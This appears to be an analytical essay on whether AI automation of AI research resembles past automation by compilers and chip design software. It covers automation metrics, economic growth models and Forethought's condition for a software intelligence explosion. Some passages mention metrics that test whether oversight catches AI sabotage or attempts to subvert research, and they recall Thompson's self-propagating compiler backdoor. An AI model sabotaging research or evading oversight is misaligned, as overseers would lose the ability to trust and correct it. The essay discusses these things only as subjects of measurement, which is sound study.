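People use many measures without agreeing on exactly what they mean. Economists argue about the right basket of goods for measuring inflation, but any reasonable basket is enough to tell 2 percent inflation from 200 percent. Similarly, an automation index that rises from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is evidence of a real change, even if nobody can say precisely what 26 percent means.

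This seems right, provided the company keeps its method the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If a new model replaced the old one as the rater between two measurements, the index could rise because the new model gave higher ratings to similar work. Re-rating some of the earlier records with the new model would help check for this.

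A steep rise in the automated share doesn't distinguish AI from a compiler. FORTRAN went from producing none of the instructions for the IBM 704 to producing more than half in less than two years. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in 15 months. Both series show rapid adoption of a useful tool. Someone who extrapolated FORTRAN's rise in 1958 would have correctly predicted that machines would soon write nearly all machine code, but would have been wrong to conclude that they would soon do nearly all programming.

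A series also stops being informative when it nears its maximum. Pistillo and colleagues think the share of code that AI writes and the ratio of agent workdays to human ones have reached that point or soon will. A company at 98 percent can gain only two more points however much its AI improves.

Price statisticians avoid some of these problems by updating the basket every year, comparing each year only with the one before, and multiplying the results. For AI research, a company could choose a new sample of tasks every few months and measure how long they take with the latest tools and with the previous ones. If the speedup was 1.2 each time, the combined speedup after five rounds would be about 2.5. New kinds of work would enter the sample soon after they appeared. But this method would measure the rate of improvement rather than the share of work that is automated.

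Some companies' thresholds already work more like this. According to Chan and colleagues, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every researcher a highly capable, mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024. The fixed year makes the comparison clearer, and nobody has to calculate what percentage of the work the assistant does.

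### Fourteen metrics and a compiler

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, rather than a single automated share, for tracking the automation of AI research, its effect on progress and people's ability to oversee it. They think no single metric is enough, but that each can make up for weaknesses in others.

They also compare AI with programming languages, but to argue that automation can sometimes make work easier to oversee. High-level languages let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. They add in a footnote that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

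One way to test the 14 metrics is to imagine a computer center that adopts FORTRAN in 1957 and reports each of them with "compiler" in place of "AI".

| Metric | Would the compiler have moved it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Performance on research tests | Yes, on tests of translating formulas, but not on choosing research ideas |
| 2. Performance compared with people and mixed teams | Yes. People with a compiler would beat people without one, but a compiler alone could do nothing |
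| 3. Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage | No |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | No |
| 5. Computation needed for a given result | Slightly. Better code would avoid some repeated calculations |
| 6. Staff reports of productivity gains | Yes, strongly at first |
| 7. Use in high-stakes decisions | No |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Yes. In the example with three tools, the compiler cuts coding from 60 percent of the programmer's time to 17 percent |
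| 9. Defects in the tool's output | Yes. There would be compiler errors to count, though probably few |
| 10. Attempts to subvert research | No |
| 11. Number of researchers and range of performance | Probably in the wrong direction, because the number of programmers grew |
| 12. How the organization uses its computers | Yes. Compiling would take up a noticeable part of computer time |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Perhaps not, if budgets for staff and computers stayed the same |
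| 14. Actions the tool may take without approval | Yes. It could write every instruction without anyone reading them |

Roughly half of the metrics would have suggested substantial automation in 1957. This doesn't make them useless, since the center really had automated a lot of work. But a company that reported similar changes today wouldn't have shown that its AI was doing anything a compiler couldn't. The breadth of the change would matter more, because a compiler could pass only a test of translation, whereas coding agents now do well on tests of many different skills.

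Metrics based on staff reports and spending would also have missed much of FORTRAN's effect. Chan and colleagues warn that people may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer regard it as part of their job, and that surveys of this kind don't capture new tasks. A programmer in 1970 who had never assigned a memory cell by hand would probably not have mentioned the compiler. The center's spending could have stayed evenly split between computers and staff even as it solved twice as many problems.

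Four metrics would not have changed. Three of them concern sabotage or other misbehavior by the AI itself. People can make a compiler do harm, but no compiler would attempt it unprompted. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly added a way to break into a computer, and that added the same trick to new versions of itself even when their source code was clean. Thompson had to design that trick. These metrics distinguish AI from a compiler, but they show how much oversight AI needs rather than how much research it does.

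The remaining metric is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or dividing computing power among teams. Chan and colleagues would ask staff whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted with few changes. A compiler would score zero on every question. The answers would be subjective, and people might play down AI's part in their own decisions. The answers could also reveal company strategy, so Chan and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest metrics to make public.

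Even all 14 metrics together could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does nearly everything but people still set the direction of research, which holds back the rest. Suppose setting the direction takes 1 percent of the original hours. When AI takes it over, the automated share of a fixed list of tasks would rise only from 99 to 100 percent, even though people would no longer limit the speed of research.

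## Where the comparison with AI research fails

Compilers and chip design software automated a large share of some technical work, and the work left to people then limited the speed of progress. AI could remove this limit, because it may learn to do the remaining work too. Even that wouldn't guarantee explosive progress, since good ideas get harder to find and testing them takes computing power.

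### The work left to people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explain how extensive automation can occur without a sharp rise in growth. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened with farming. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential but hard to improve.

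The same can happen within research. Suppose 100 researchers share 100 equally demanding tasks, all essential. If machines take over 90, each remaining task has ten researchers instead of one. Research speeds up, but the tasks people still do soon limit it again. In the model, a single jump like this doesn't change the long-run growth rate if steady growth takes ever more research effort, as it did for chips.

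Charles Jones, one of the three economists, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose instead that machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year. The number of researchers per task then doubles every year, even if nobody hires more researchers. Aghion and colleagues find that this kind of automation raises the growth rate, but the rate stays constant as the automated share approaches 100 percent. The limit disappears only when machines do every research task. New ideas then raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. In the model, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

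All this assumes that a surplus of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. In a more flexible version of the model, an explosion can start well before full automation. The condition is

σ / (1 − α) × β / (1 − φ) > 1

Here α is the share of tasks in ordinary production that machines do, and β is their share of research tasks. σ is how strongly ideas raise output, and φ is how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If σ is 1, φ is 0 and machines do half of the tasks in ordinary production, an explosion begins once they do more than half of the research tasks.

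The older tools fit the strict version better. Compilers made translating formulas into machine code almost effortless, but no amount of translation could replace a good idea for a program. Chip companies could place and wire millions of gates automatically, but they still spent about half their project time looking for mistakes.

### New tasks

People also found new work. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which some research automates existing tasks and some creates new ones. If both happen at the same rate, the automated share of tasks does not rise. This could explain why growth stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation. The "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe is the same idea applied to AI research.

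The forecast depends on whether the tasks people still do are left over from earlier automation or new. Automation shortens a list of leftover tasks and may eventually finish it, but the list has no end if new tasks keep appearing.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) doubt that new tasks are the right way to think about this. If every task is essential, adding one creates another possible bottleneck and could lower output. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

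The five cases include both old tasks that grew and new tasks. Verification was an old task, because engineers always had to check chips. Writing evaluators for AlphaEvolve was closer to a new one. In either case, the older tools couldn't do the work that became most important after those tools arrived.

### One fixed job

When programmers' work shifted toward deciding what a program should do, compilers couldn't automate that work. Today's compilers handle far more languages and machines than the FORTRAN compiler did, but they still translate code, and automating another kind of work required inventing another tool.

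Language models have already taken on work that hardly existed before them. Companies use one model to grade another's output, and Toner and colleagues say this now happens on a massive scale to filter training data and mark solutions. An AI company employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. At Anthropic, AI also does nearly all the checking of agents' records.

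The tasks that AI has taken over may be unusually well suited to it. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" if its instructions are imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or success is hard to measure. Few tests include messy tasks, because such tasks are hard to mark. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting a research strategy. Test scores could therefore rise quickly while AI makes little progress on the tasks that people will give up last. Anthropic's tests found that its best model usually made worse choices than a researcher who had chosen well.

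The most important difference between AI and a compiler is still that AI can do more kinds of work with every version. The history of compilers shows that people keep finding work that a narrow tool can't do, but this is weak evidence that they will keep finding work that AI can't do. However, AI has so far taken over only some of the new tasks that automation creates, and the rest may be enough to hold research back.

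### Working from a vague request

A compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket, but a coding agent can start from a request to find out why a training run is slow, even if the person asking doesn't know where the fault is. By Anthropic's rating, Claude already does about a quarter of the company's AI research and development this way.

Compilers also let people leave out details. A FORTRAN programmer didn't have to say where the computer should store each number. The compiler filled this in by fixed rules that preserved the program's meaning, so programmers rarely had to read the compiled code. An agent, however, has to guess what the person wanted. Design Conductor sometimes guessed wrong and produced a much slower processor, and someone has to notice such mistakes.

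AI's ability to accept vague requests moves some work from giving instructions to checking results, so it saves less work than it first appears to. This ability would matter much more if AI could also reliably tell whether a result was what the person had in mind, because it could then do messy tasks too.

### Finding a better version of itself

GCC can only make its next version faster, while AI can also contribute ideas to its successors. AlphaEvolve found a rule that shortened the training of new Gemini models. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI.

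These gains may come in spurts, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two reasons:

- Some improvements have a low ceiling. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.
- AI may improve only one of two processes that training requires. If each costs 50 units of computing power and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55. Making that process free would save only another five.

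Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes little computing to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new network design takes a lot of computing because it requires training a network. They also report that in AI companies' own tests, recent models generally do better on optimization problems than people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on them, but solve few of the complex debugging problems.

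AI can thus improve its successors in a way that no compiler can. But most of the improvements so far had a clear score to aim for, and a company could use up many of these before AI learned to find improvements that have no such score.

### Months instead of decades

Commercial logic synthesis came three decades after the first compilers, whereas Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding and began to lead some of its research within about a year and a half.

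FORTRAN spread nearly as quickly, and from 1990 to 2009 a new tool or method for chip design arrived about every two years. But going from automating one kind of work to automating another took decades. That gap is now much shorter because each new AI model can take on several more kinds of work at once.

A shorter gap makes growth faster but doesn't necessarily make it accelerate. In the model with 100 researchers, growth is steady whether machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year or half of them. Aghion and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote to their model of the whole economy. If automation is fast enough compared with investment, nearly all income may eventually go to the owners of machines, and the work left to people no longer holds growth back in the same way.

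Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, but it leaves people less time to find mistakes or create new kinds of work before the next model arrives.

### More computing power, more researchers

A company with twice as many computers can compile twice as many programs, but it still needs people to improve the compiler. If AI could do all of the research, doubling the computing power would also double the number of researchers.

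Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterward run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years, they could run many millions of copies.

But each copy might accomplish very little at first. Forethought considers a case in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Later improvements in efficiency would let each copy do more.

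The copies also have to share chips with the experiments they design. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand more AI researchers might only lengthen the wait to run experiments. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, earlier tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

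In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds it worthwhile to shift computing power toward AI labor, although the initial share could have been close to zero.

With earlier tools, more computing power could not take the place of more researchers. If AI makes this possible, the feedback loop between better tools and further research will be much tighter than in chip design. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

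### Forethought's condition

Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all AI research with a fixed amount of hardware. The answer depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods and data. An improvement in what AI can do counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would.

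Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling while the number of researchers doubles, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months.

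When r equals 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. This is the dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the first five doublings if the first takes a month.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
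|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even the slowing case brings a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year, which Forethought thinks may be similar to the current yearly pace, including hardware growth. An explosion would eventually reach physical limits, and r would then fall below 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. Forethought collects these estimates:

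| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, on questionable assumptions |
| Graphics processors, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware | about 7 |

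Hardware has the highest value in the table, although Forethought notes that the two hardware figures may be somewhat too high. Yet hardware never had a research explosion, because people did the research. Doubling a chip's power gave engineers faster software, but it didn't double the number of engineers. A value above 1 leads to an explosion only if the technology can do its own research.

Compiler progress might have failed to accelerate even with automated researchers. Scott estimates the gain from compiler optimization at 3 to 5 percent a year. Forethought estimates that programming jobs in the United States grew about 7 percent a year. If compiler research grew as fast, r would be only about 0.4 to 0.7. This figure is very rough, since compiler research may have grown at a different rate. But it suggests that compilers, which could rebuild themselves, improved too slowly, whereas chips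 improved quickly enough for the research they took but couldn't do that research themselves.

### The objection from scarce experiments

AI might have a high r and also do its own research. Forethought thinks r for AI software is probably between 1 and 4. This is higher than for image recognition alone, because several kinds of improvement multiply one another and AI also gains new abilities. With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

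The lower guess reflects a serious problem with the historical estimates. Researchers' computers improved at the same time as AI software, and people may have found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments. If so, the estimates overstate how much the researchers themselves contributed, and progress could slow sharply once computing power stopped growing.

Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also says AI researchers could find design faults before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

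But small experiments may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. In other words, many advances help mainly when training is very large. As an extreme example, suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing until the company gets more chips.

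Gundlach's result has another possible explanation. People may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected computing power to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find them.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models can take months to train and this limits how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next. Forethought answers that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times as large by today's measure in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

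The range from 0.5 to 2 includes both a clear slowdown and a clear explosion, so an explosion is plausible but unproven. The main uncertainty is about experiments, and the history of compilers can't resolve it.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the current loop, which still includes people. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call an acceleration an intelligence explosion only if capabilities would become infinite in a finite time.

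Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is the same as r. They use 1, because AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled.
2. How much a better model raises research effort.
3. How much better algorithms improve the model. They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

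Since r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep up the pace. Because gains compound, a gain of about 15 percent for each of the 4.5 points would roughly do this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at about 9 percent, which means a doubling of efficiency raises research effort only about one and a half times, and the pace gradually slows.

The figure of 9 percent per point comes from very little data. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and brought no clear productivity gain. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9 percent per point.

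The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain was very likely exaggerated and because that gain covers only people's own productivity. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. If r were 2, the top of Forethought's range, the threshold would fall to about 7.5 percent and the loop would already be strong enough. The average gain per point can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by a third and the last eight tripled it, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight would have added nearly 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

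They published this in September, before METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A doubled pace is consistent with a stronger loop, but it doesn't show that the loop could continue on its own, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

In practice, better models also earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues find that such economic loops make an acceleration easier to sustain, though they work more slowly than software improvements. An acceleration might also be narrow, with AI quickly getting better at improving algorithms and at other tasks with easily checked answers, while its usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly.

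### Whether the older tools sped up progress after all

The comparison may also understate the importance of the older tools. Compilers and chip design software helped computing improve at a fairly steady rate for decades, and without them the rate might have fallen. If so, the steady growth already includes their effect, and the lack of an explosion doesn't show that they mattered little.

Jones and Tonetti provide some evidence for this from the American economy as a whole. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, about 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If productivity had doubled over the period, for example, it would have risen by only about 9 percent without the further automation.

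Their explanation is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Switching a task to a machine saves little at first, when the machine and the person cost about the same, but the machine's advantage grows every year. Compilers fit this explanation well, because once a computer did the translating, translation became cheaper with every new generation of computers.

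The figures need some caution because the paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They also studied broad industries rather than compilers or chip design.

In their simulations of the future, automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth still reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income becomes infinite only when machines take over the last essential tasks, which happens around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has.

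The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks these tasks will be automated earlier than Jones assumes, so he expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. His post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent that year.

If Jones and Tonetti are right, the older tools may have been part of an acceleration too slow for anyone to notice. That is a good answer to the claim that the tools made little difference. But it doesn't make the tools' high automation shares a warning sign, because those shares coincided with steady growth for decades. If steady progress always depended on automating more tasks, some of AI's contribution may only keep progress from slowing down, and only the contribution beyond that would accelerate it.

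The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Work automated | Loop to the tool itself | What people still did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN and the first compilers | Writing machine instructions and assigning memory | Indirect, through researchers who used FORTRAN for early AI programs | Chose problems and methods, wrote statements, found mistakes | Debugged instructions at about a quarter of the cost, and more programmers |
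| Compilers that compile themselves | Translating the compiler's own source code | Direct, but it passed on only speed | Invented and tested new optimizations | One speedup, then slow progress by people |
| Chip design software | Choosing, placing and wiring gates, and much of the checking | Through faster chips, for decades | Specified chips, chose tests, looked for mistakes | Steady doubling of chip density, with ever more researchers |
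| Tools of machine learning research | Deriving gradients, writing common GPU code, searching for settings | Weak in 2025, when AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent | Devised new kinds of model, wrote evaluators, chose projects | Cheaper experiments, with no good measure of the overall speedup |
| AI coding agents at Anthropic | Most code and a growing part of research | The strongest of the five, but probably not yet self-sustaining | Set the direction, supervised agents, approved results | Models improving about twice as fast, by METR's uncertain estimate |
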